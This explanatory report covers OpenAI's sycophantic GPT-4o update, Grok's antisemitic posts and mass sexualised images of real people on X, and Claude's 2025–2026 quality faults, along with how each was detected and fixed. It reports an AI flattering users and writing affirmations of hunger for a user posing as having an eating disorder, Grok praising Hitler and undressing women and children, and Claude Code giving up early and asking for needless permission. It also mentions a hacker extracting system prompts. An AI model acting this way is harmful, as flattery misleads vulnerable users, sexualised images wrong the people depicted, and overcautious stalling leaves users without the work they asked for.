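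Thumbs ratings are still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a sharp fall in approval would be a good alarm for broken answers. To detect flattery, however, OpenAI needed a measure that flattery does not improve, such as a separate grader's count of flattering answers or the judgement of testers who were not themselves being flattered.

The thumbs data's share of the fault is less certain. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI also blames changes to how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

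### What the complaints added

One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and the model wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

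A thumbs-up comes from the person the model has just praised, and it doesn't record why that person was pleased. When a conversation is posted publicly, thousands of other people can read the question and judge whether the praise was deserved. They can also see how bad the worst cases are, which an average hides. If one answer in 1,000 encouraged something dangerous and all of those answers went from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

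A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the fix. According to Fortune (2025), his version of the earlier prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". This instruction could have added to the flattery, but the text comes from the hacker, and OpenAI's explanation focuses on training.

The complaints could not show how common the flattery was, because they came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, some of whom were trying to make the model look foolish. Most people may well have liked the update, as users in the A/B tests had. The examples in the complaints mattered because OpenAI would not defend those answers, however many people enjoyed them.

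It is also hard to tell how much the complaints sped up the correction. OpenAI says it spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but doesn't say which of these convinced it to act. The earliest warning came from internal testers before launch, but OpenAI acted only once the public was complaining too.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

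OpenAI's two posts list many intended changes. The table gives the main ones and how much is known about each as of late 2026.

| Promise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Make sycophancy tests part of the launch process | Done for GPT-5; less clear for later models |
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch | Partial: reviews before release now cover emotional reliance |
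| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Done in several ways |
| Give more weight to spot checks by staff | Unknown |
| Offer some updates first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase | Unknown |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Unknown |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Done by late 2025 |

The clearest evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model that August. On a fixed set of prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of the fast version, the check that had failed in April. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI called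 the A/B results preliminary.

GPT-5's training used a sycophancy score as a reward signal. This targets the fault directly, but it could recreate the April problem in a new form. If the same grader scores both the training and test answers, the model may learn kinds of flattery that the grader doesn't detect, and the test will miss them too. OpenAI does not say whether it used separate graders.

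OpenAI then built tests for related faults. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced one for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and one for responses to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Only 51% of answers from the August version of GPT-5, which was already in use, passed the first test, and only 27% passed the second. An October update raised the figures to 98% and 93%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the low starting scores do not reflect ordinary use, but they show that a model can improve greatly on a sycophancy test and still have serious related faults.

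Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI has included both new tests in its standard pre-release safety review. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content on prompts that resemble real traffic.

Sycophancy results are harder to find in the later documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives no sycophancy score in its sections on safety, health, hallucination and bias, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives none in its sections on safety, health and alignment. Both report simulated long conversations that test emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. But the published tests would not necessarily catch a model that praises a soggy cereal cafe as a business idea, since a user can get bad business advice without becoming dependent or deluded.

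OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, which by then was the subject of several lawsuits. Outside evidence suggests that later models are better, at least in the most serious cases. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, cites a study in which GPT-5.2 performed substantially more safely than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, separately found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage dependence.

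There is less evidence on everyday flattery, and users disagree about it. According to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some people on Reddit say ChatGPT flatters noticeably less, some say it is as sycophantic as ever, and others think the flattery has only become harder to detect.

TechRadar's writer ran five small tests. In one, the writer claimed that social media had made people happier, and ChatGPT agreed only "with part of" the claim. When the writer claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes". ChatGPT qualified both answers, and a single pair of replies may differ by chance.

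## Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images, 2025 and 2026

People found out about the flattering GPT-4o update because some users posted their private chats. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publishes many of its answers itself. It has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns, and anyone there can tag the account and get a public reply. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in such replies. Around the turn of 2026 it posted sexualised pictures of real people, probably millions of them. (xAI is now called SpaceXAI.)

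### Sixteen hours in July 2025

The antisemitic posts followed a change to Grok's instructions. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions it no longer used. Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* quotes the part of the statement in which xAI said the language model itself had not changed.

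xAI searched for the cause by ablation, which means taking out pieces of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour goes away. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Grok therefore took its lead from the posts around it, including extremist ones. In one thread it drew attention to a user's Jewish surname and said that Hitler "would have called it out and crushed it", as Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) reported. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

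| Pacific time | Event | Time since the update |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm | The faulty code goes live | 0 |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices bad answers and starts investigating | 7 to 13 hours |
| Tuesday, about 3 pm | xAI disables the bot on X | 16 hours |
| Tuesday, by 6.08 pm | xAI announces that it is removing posts | 19 hours |
| Saturday 12 July | xAI apologises and explains the cause | over 4 days |

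The 3 pm entry is calculated from xAI's figure of 16 hours. The range for the morning assumes that it ran from 6 am to noon, so mitigation took between three and nine hours. xAI switched off very little. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reports that Grok could still reply on X with images but no longer with text, and Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still chat with it in private. xAI later removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

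It is less clear who noticed first. xAI's apology says only that the company "observed undesired responses" that morning. But its announcement on Tuesday evening, quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), described its actions "since being made aware of the content" and credited the millions of users on X with helping it to identify problems quickly. This suggests that users alerted xAI, or at least that they noticed no later than its own staff. The announcement also mentioned a new measure to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Text classifiers can easily detect praise for Hitler, so a working filter of this kind would probably have stopped many of the posts.

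xAI had promised closer supervision only two months earlier. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company undertook to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop staff from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers that automatic checks missed. The July instructions came in through other code, so publishing and reviewing the prompt may not have helped. The round-the-clock team should have, since the posts were public from the moment Grok wrote them.

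xAI's account of July is nevertheless more useful than most. It gives a time, a mechanism and the actual lines, and the explanation is plausible. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence in the instructions can fundamentally change how such a system responds. Outsiders can't verify the 16 hours, though. Musk had announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to that update. If some of the behaviour began then, the fault was live for days. xAI also deleted many of the posts and gave no count of them, which leaves the exposure unknown.

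### The surge in image requests

The problem with sexualised images had a much longer history. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". X restricted the feature more than seven months after that report.

On 29 December 2025, X launched a new tool for editing images with Grok. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok's account published 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs,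 put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Requests surge after Musk's post |
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers report the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacts X |
| 8 January | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
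| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users |
| 15 January | A woman whose photos users had altered sues xAI in New York |

Victims complained in public while this was going on. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January under a sexualised picture of herself. Developers normally receive complaints from their own users, but here the people harmed were often bystanders. A thumbs-up button would have recorded the satisfaction of the person who requested the picture, not the objection of the person shown in it. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account. Almost all were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post.

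### How outsiders counted the images

Outsiders could count the images because Grok's account posted them publicly. No comparable count exists for the GPT-4o update, because only OpenAI had the conversations.

In an early estimate, the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December. Indicator reports that the company called this estimate conservative. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that, less than a week later, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a full day, or 112 a minute. The methods differ, so the two figures do not measure growth precisely.

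Three groups sampled the images:

| Group | Period | Images examined | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | A Gemini model judged each image; a person checked 100 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Two AI models; staff checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | AI-assisted classification | 65% were sexualised; 0.5% were sexualised images of likely children |

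The center is a non-profit that studies online hate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, 101 of which appeared to show children. The center scaled these counts up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period and estimated that about 3.0 million were sexualised and about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

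For a random sample, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share found and n the size of the sample. With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, this comes to 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way on the three million. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 pictures. Chance alone could move that number by about 20, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the range as its bottom. It also equates the center's category, which included swimwear, with a legal one.

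These margins cover only sampling error, not mistakes by the AI classifiers or disagreements about what counts as sexualised, which probably matter more. The gap between 41% and 65% is far too large to be due to chance, but the Times counted only women and chose a cautious threshold, while the center also counted men and children. As a rough check, 81% of the images AI Forensics found with people in minimal clothing showed women, so such images of women made up about 43% of its sample, close to the Times's 41%.

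The counts of children are harder to reconcile. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing among 20,000, less than a third of the center's count from a sample of the same size. The difference may be because the definitions differ and most of the period Bouchaud studied came before Musk's post.

SpaceDaily noted that the center did not report how many of the people pictured had consented, and someone who asks Grok to edit their own photo to show them in swimwear harms nobody. Musk sued the center in 2023 over its data collection and lost, although an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the Times used different data and its own classifiers, and still estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Even if most of those women had consented, several hundred thousand images would have been made without consent.

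### What each restriction left open

X first responded through its safety account, which warned early in January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). With this response, X blamed the people writing the requests and left the feature unchanged.

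The first real mitigation came on 8 January, when X limited the feature to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. Subscribers could still make them, however, and people who did not pay could still use X's separate editing button or Grok's website and app. Critics complained that X was now charging for something it should have removed.

The rule of 14 January dealt with the requests themselves. X stated that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked altered pictures of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated ones only where they were illegal.

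Several outsiders then tested whether it worked. Conger and colleagues reported that by 22 January Grok's account was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The website and app still made sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also mentions reports that the app was still undressing real people. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok continued to make sexualised images of people even when testers told it that the subjects had not consented.

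Blocking new images did not remove the old ones either. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the center's sample were still publicly accessible on X, according to Holyrood. People keep seeing bad answers on a social network until someone deletes them, so more work remains after a developer stops the fault than is usual with a private chat, where each answer has one reader.

The tests also show the limits of public output as an alarm. Anybody could count the pictures on X, but outsiders couldn't see what people made in the app, which included some of the worst material. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. When X restricted the public account and left the app open, the number of publicly visible images fell by more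 than the total number being made did, and nobody outside the company could measure the difference. Access to public posts isn't guaranteed either. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images on the network.

### Regulators as an alarm that compels correction

A company may disagree with a complaint about a fault, but a regulator can also penalise it for leaving the fault in place. Indonesia and Malaysia did this most directly by blocking access to Grok, and the Philippines followed on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block five days later in exchange for xAI's commitment to remove certain tools, and Malaysia lifted its own on 23 January, after X had announced further safety measures. The timing doesn't prove that the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks caused the worldwide rule of 14 January, since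 X also faced press coverage and investigations in several countries that week.

Ofcom's investigation was slower. By its October update, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had gathered its evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X decided what to remove, but it had not reached even a provisional finding on whether X had broken the law (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

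The investigation still led xAI to make changes. Ofcom had no power to investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. But after Ofcom raised the matter, xAI restricted that service too, preventing people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom dates this to around January, which is hard to reconcile with what the Times found on 22 January, unless the change came shortly afterwards or applied only in Britain. By October xAI had also stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image generator.

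Ofcom has also secured targets for how quickly X reviews complaints, though for a different kind of content. In May 2026 X promised to review UK users' reports of illegal hate and terror posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X met both targets, according to its first quarterly figures. Ofcom plans to check those figures against its own tests, and remains concerned about how well X takes such posts down after reviewing them.

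The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess the risks of their own services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three risk assessments mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the network. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

In early December 2026 the European Commission's investigation of Grok was still undecided. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports only two fines under the act so far. The Commission imposed one of them, €120 million against X, in December 2025, before the surge in images. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the week Vergnolle was writing. She doubts that new rules are the best answer while regulators have yet to enforce the existing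 ones vigorously.

### Why xAI corrected the posts faster than the images

In July 2025 xAI disowned Grok's antisemitic posts as soon as it looked into them. Nobody at the company wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI lost nothing by removing the old instructions. It acted within hours of recognising the fault.

X had just launched the image feature, and its owner, Elon Musk, was promoting it. On 6 January, two days before the first restriction, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. X limited the feature eight days after the surge began and banned its central use after 14. The company was slow to recognise that this was a fault. A failure to notice the images can't explain the delay, because they were on X's own site and Musk had set off the trend.

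Some of the delay may have had better reasons. A rule against revealing clothing needs software that can tell a real person from an invented one and a leotard from a bikini, and building that takes longer than deleting three lines of text. Staffing may also have contributed. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report that Vergnolle cites.

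But X could presumably have paused image replies in January, and left text replies on, before it had finished writing a rule. In July xAI had done the reverse, turning off the account's text replies and leaving the images on. The Times's estimate works out at an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If X had paused image replies on 2 January, when French ministers went to the prosecutors, it would have prevented roughly 1.2 million of these images by the 8th, when it restricted the feature.

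## Claude's degraded answers, 2025 and 2026

Grok's bad answers were public on X, but when Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers in August 2025, each user saw only their own conversations. Language models also give occasional bad answers in normal use. The faults were in the servers that ran the models, not in the models themselves, and Anthropic took about four weeks to find and start fixing the longest-running one. In March and April 2026 the company introduced three more faults, this time in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It published a detailed postmortem each time.

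### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs). It sells access directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time but affected different models on different machines.

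| Fault | Went live | Models | Repair | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September, complete everywhere by 18 September | 30 to the first fix, up to 44 to the last |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler error in token selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 or 10 for Haiku 3.5, 17 or 18 for Opus 3 |

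Anthropic gives both dates for the start of the compiler error.

Anthropic misrouted some Sonnet 4 requests to servers it had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Ordinary short requests got worse answers there. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

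About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually did too. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other. The problem was much rarer on the cloud services, where the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

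Anthropic doesn't publish request counts, so the number of affected requests is unknown, but the daily percentages suggest when most of them occurred. If traffic was steady, 24 days at 0.8% add up to 19.2% of one day's requests. The six days from 29 August to 4 September would match that total if the share averaged 3.2%. It peaked at 16%, so those six days may well have produced more faulty answers than the 24 before them.

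A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally corrupted Claude's output by giving a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Software can easily detect stray characters, and Anthropic has since added tests for them to its release process.

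On 9 September, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had rolled out the misrouting fix and resolved the problem (*Model output quality*, 2025). According to its postmortem, the rollout on Anthropic's own platform was finished by 16 September, so some users may have still been affected for up to a week after the announcement.

### How the compiler error removed the best token

The compiler error was the hardest fault to find. Before Claude's servers pick the next token, they narrow the choice to the most likely ones, which typically make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. On TPUs the probabilities are spread over many chips, which have to work together to find the largest. The error developed in four steps:

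1. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes lost the most likely token when the service was set to always pick it. They added a workaround.
2. They later found the cause. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, had switched some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 0.3124 and 0.3121. They tie at three decimal places but not at four, so steps that round differently can disagree about which token is the most likely.
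3. In late August 2025, Anthropic released new code that fixed this mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a second error. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the best token.

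Batch sizes vary with server load, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The error also appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there anyway. Anthropic then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why the evaluations missed the server faults

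Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and tries the change on a small canary group. These checks missed the faults, according to Anthropic, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it picks a wrong token halfway through a solution and then corrects itself, the benchmark still counts the answer as right, even though the user has to read a confusing answer.

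Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answered 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and sending a request to the wrong server halved its chance of a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall score would fall by 0.36 percentage points, much less than the nearly two points it can vary by chance. At 16%, it would fall by 7.2 points, which the test would easily detect, but only if it ran on the live service, through the same load balancer as users' requests. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

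Users began complaining in early August. By the end of the month, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly throttling its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand. It opened an investigation in late August, so users were already complaining for most of the time it took to detect the misrouting. Its privacy rules then slowed the investigation, since engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not reported.

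### What a daily complaint count can show

Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. An example makes this plausible, though all its numbers are invented except the two shares, 0.8% and 16%. Suppose Claude handles 10 million requests a day, and users normally complain about 1 in 10,000 of them, but about 1 in 1,000 when the answer is faulty.

| | No fault | 0.8% affected | 16% affected |
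|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 0 | 80,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Complaints about faulty answers | 0 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Complaints about other answers | 1,000 | 992 | 840 |
| All complaints | 1,000 | 1,072 | 2,440 |
| Rise | – | 72 | 1,440 |

A daily count that averages 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32 (its square root) from chance alone. A rise of 72 is about 2.3 standard deviations, and chance produces a rise at least that large roughly one day in 90. A rise of 1,440 is about 46 standard deviations, which is too large to be explained by chance.

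The small fault would become clearer with time if the normal rate of complaints stayed the same. After a week, the excess would be 504 complaints on a base of 7,000, or six standard deviations. But the normal rate changes with events such as a price rise, a competitor's new model or an angry thread on Reddit, and the effect may last for weeks. If such events typically move the count by 10%, or 100 complaints a day, an extra 72 will not stand out, however long the team waits.

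### Sorting complaints by recent change

The same 80 complaints are much easier to notice if the developer knows which servers produced the answers. Suppose all 80,000 misrouted requests went to one pool of servers that handled nothing else. That pool would normally draw 8 complaints a day, but it now draws 80. A general 10% rise in complaints could not explain the difference, because it would raise the expected number only from 8 to 8.8.

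If the pool also handled 720,000 healthy requests, the developer would expect 80 complaints and receive 152. That would still be eight standard deviations above normal, because the pool handles only 8% of the traffic, so most unrelated complaints come from elsewhere.

Besides the server pool, a developer can record the chip, model version, code version and system prompt behind each answer, then compare complaint rates between requests that a recent change affected and those it didn't. OpenAI later used a similar method when it counted its models' mentions of goblins by personality setting. Sorting by topic, as Clio does, would have helped less with the misrouted requests, because it would have scattered them across many clusters.

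Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine. If engineers had made dozens of changes that week, the dates alone would have been weak evidence. A thumbs-down in the app can include a record of how the servers handled the request, which a Reddit post usually can't.

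The method produces false alarms of its own. A developer that checks 200 recent changes and investigates every rise of 2.3 standard deviations will find about two by chance, so it needs a higher threshold. The developer also needs some requests that the change did not affect. If everybody gets a new version at once, the developer can only compare complaints before and after the release, which mixes the effect of the change with all the outside influences. A staged release avoids this because the people still on the old version serve as a comparison group.

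### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months after the server faults, programmers were complaining again. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, traces the problems to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect businesses that used the models directly through the API.

| Change | Went live | Withdrawn or fixed | Days live |
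|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

**Lowered reasoning effort.** A setting called effort controls how much Claude reasons before it answers. Anthropic set the default to high in February. Claude then sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen, and it used up people's usage allowances. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the decision in the program.

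Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first responded by making the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. That might have meant they were content, although people rarely change defaults. The company eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it. Better monitoring would not have shortened the 34 days by much, because Anthropic had measured the loss of quality before the release and accepted it, misjudging how much users would mind.

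**Discarded reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. The servers also cache the conversation, keeping a temporary processed copy to save work. If the user is away for more than an hour, the cache expires and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that a user returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use up a significant part of their allowance on one message, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

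Anthropic's remedy was meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made the program delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude lost even its reasoning about that task. It became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept making the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

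Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal tests. While investigating the complaints about Claude Code, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the instruction had lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it in the next release.

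At least one of the three changes was live on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. None was live between 10 and 16 April, except perhaps for people who had not yet installed the bug fix. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints in Fortune on 14 April, during this gap. An engineer who read the article and tested the current version that day might have found nothing wrong.

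### Why staff use did not reveal the changes

Staff are often the first to encounter a fault, but many Anthropic employees were using a version of Claude Code with new features under test instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing also made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

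The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which automatic tests rarely include. It passed several human and automated code reviews as well as Anthropic's tests, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automatic review tool on the faulty code. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the related code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the tool would raise.

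The brevity instruction's effect was hard to notice because it was small. A programmer whose success rate falls by 3%, from 80 tasks in 100 to between 77 and 78, will probably blame the tasks.

Some users had more systematic evidence. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude's reasoning had become much shallower since February, VentureBeat reported. She also counted how often an automatic check caught Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, according to TechRadar.

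Cherny, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that a February update hid Claude's reasoning from the screen but did not reduce it. Laurenzo's estimate of reasoning depth may therefore have reflected a change in the display. The three changes in the postmortem can't explain a decline that began in February, because the earliest dates from 4 March. The early-March rise in bad behaviour fits the lowered effort much better, and InfoQ judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the causes Anthropic found.

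Anthropic says it had been looking into complaints since early March. But according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), its first public messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company later credited the repairs mostly to users, especially those who sent reports from inside the program or posted examples that others could reproduce. An engineer can run such an example even when the number of complaints looks normal.

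After the server faults, Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests and continuous evaluation of its live systems. It says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that its servers were working properly, so some of these measures may have helped. But the new faults were in the product built around the model. Anthropic now intends to have more of its staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence. One Reddit user claimed that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, but InfoQ does not report any confirmation from the company.

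### Daily public benchmarks

Outsiders can check a model's quality by giving it the same kind of test every day. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the independent group MarginLab to do this. MarginLab's tracker runs the latest version of Claude Code on programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. Because it tests the whole product rather than the API, it can detect faults like those of 2026.

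The tracker's weakness is its size. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that it runs 50 tasks a day and gives the change in the success rate that it needs before it can rule out chance:

| Tasks | Days of testing | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 13.8% |
| 350 | 7 | 4.8% |
| 1,400 | 28 | 2.3% |

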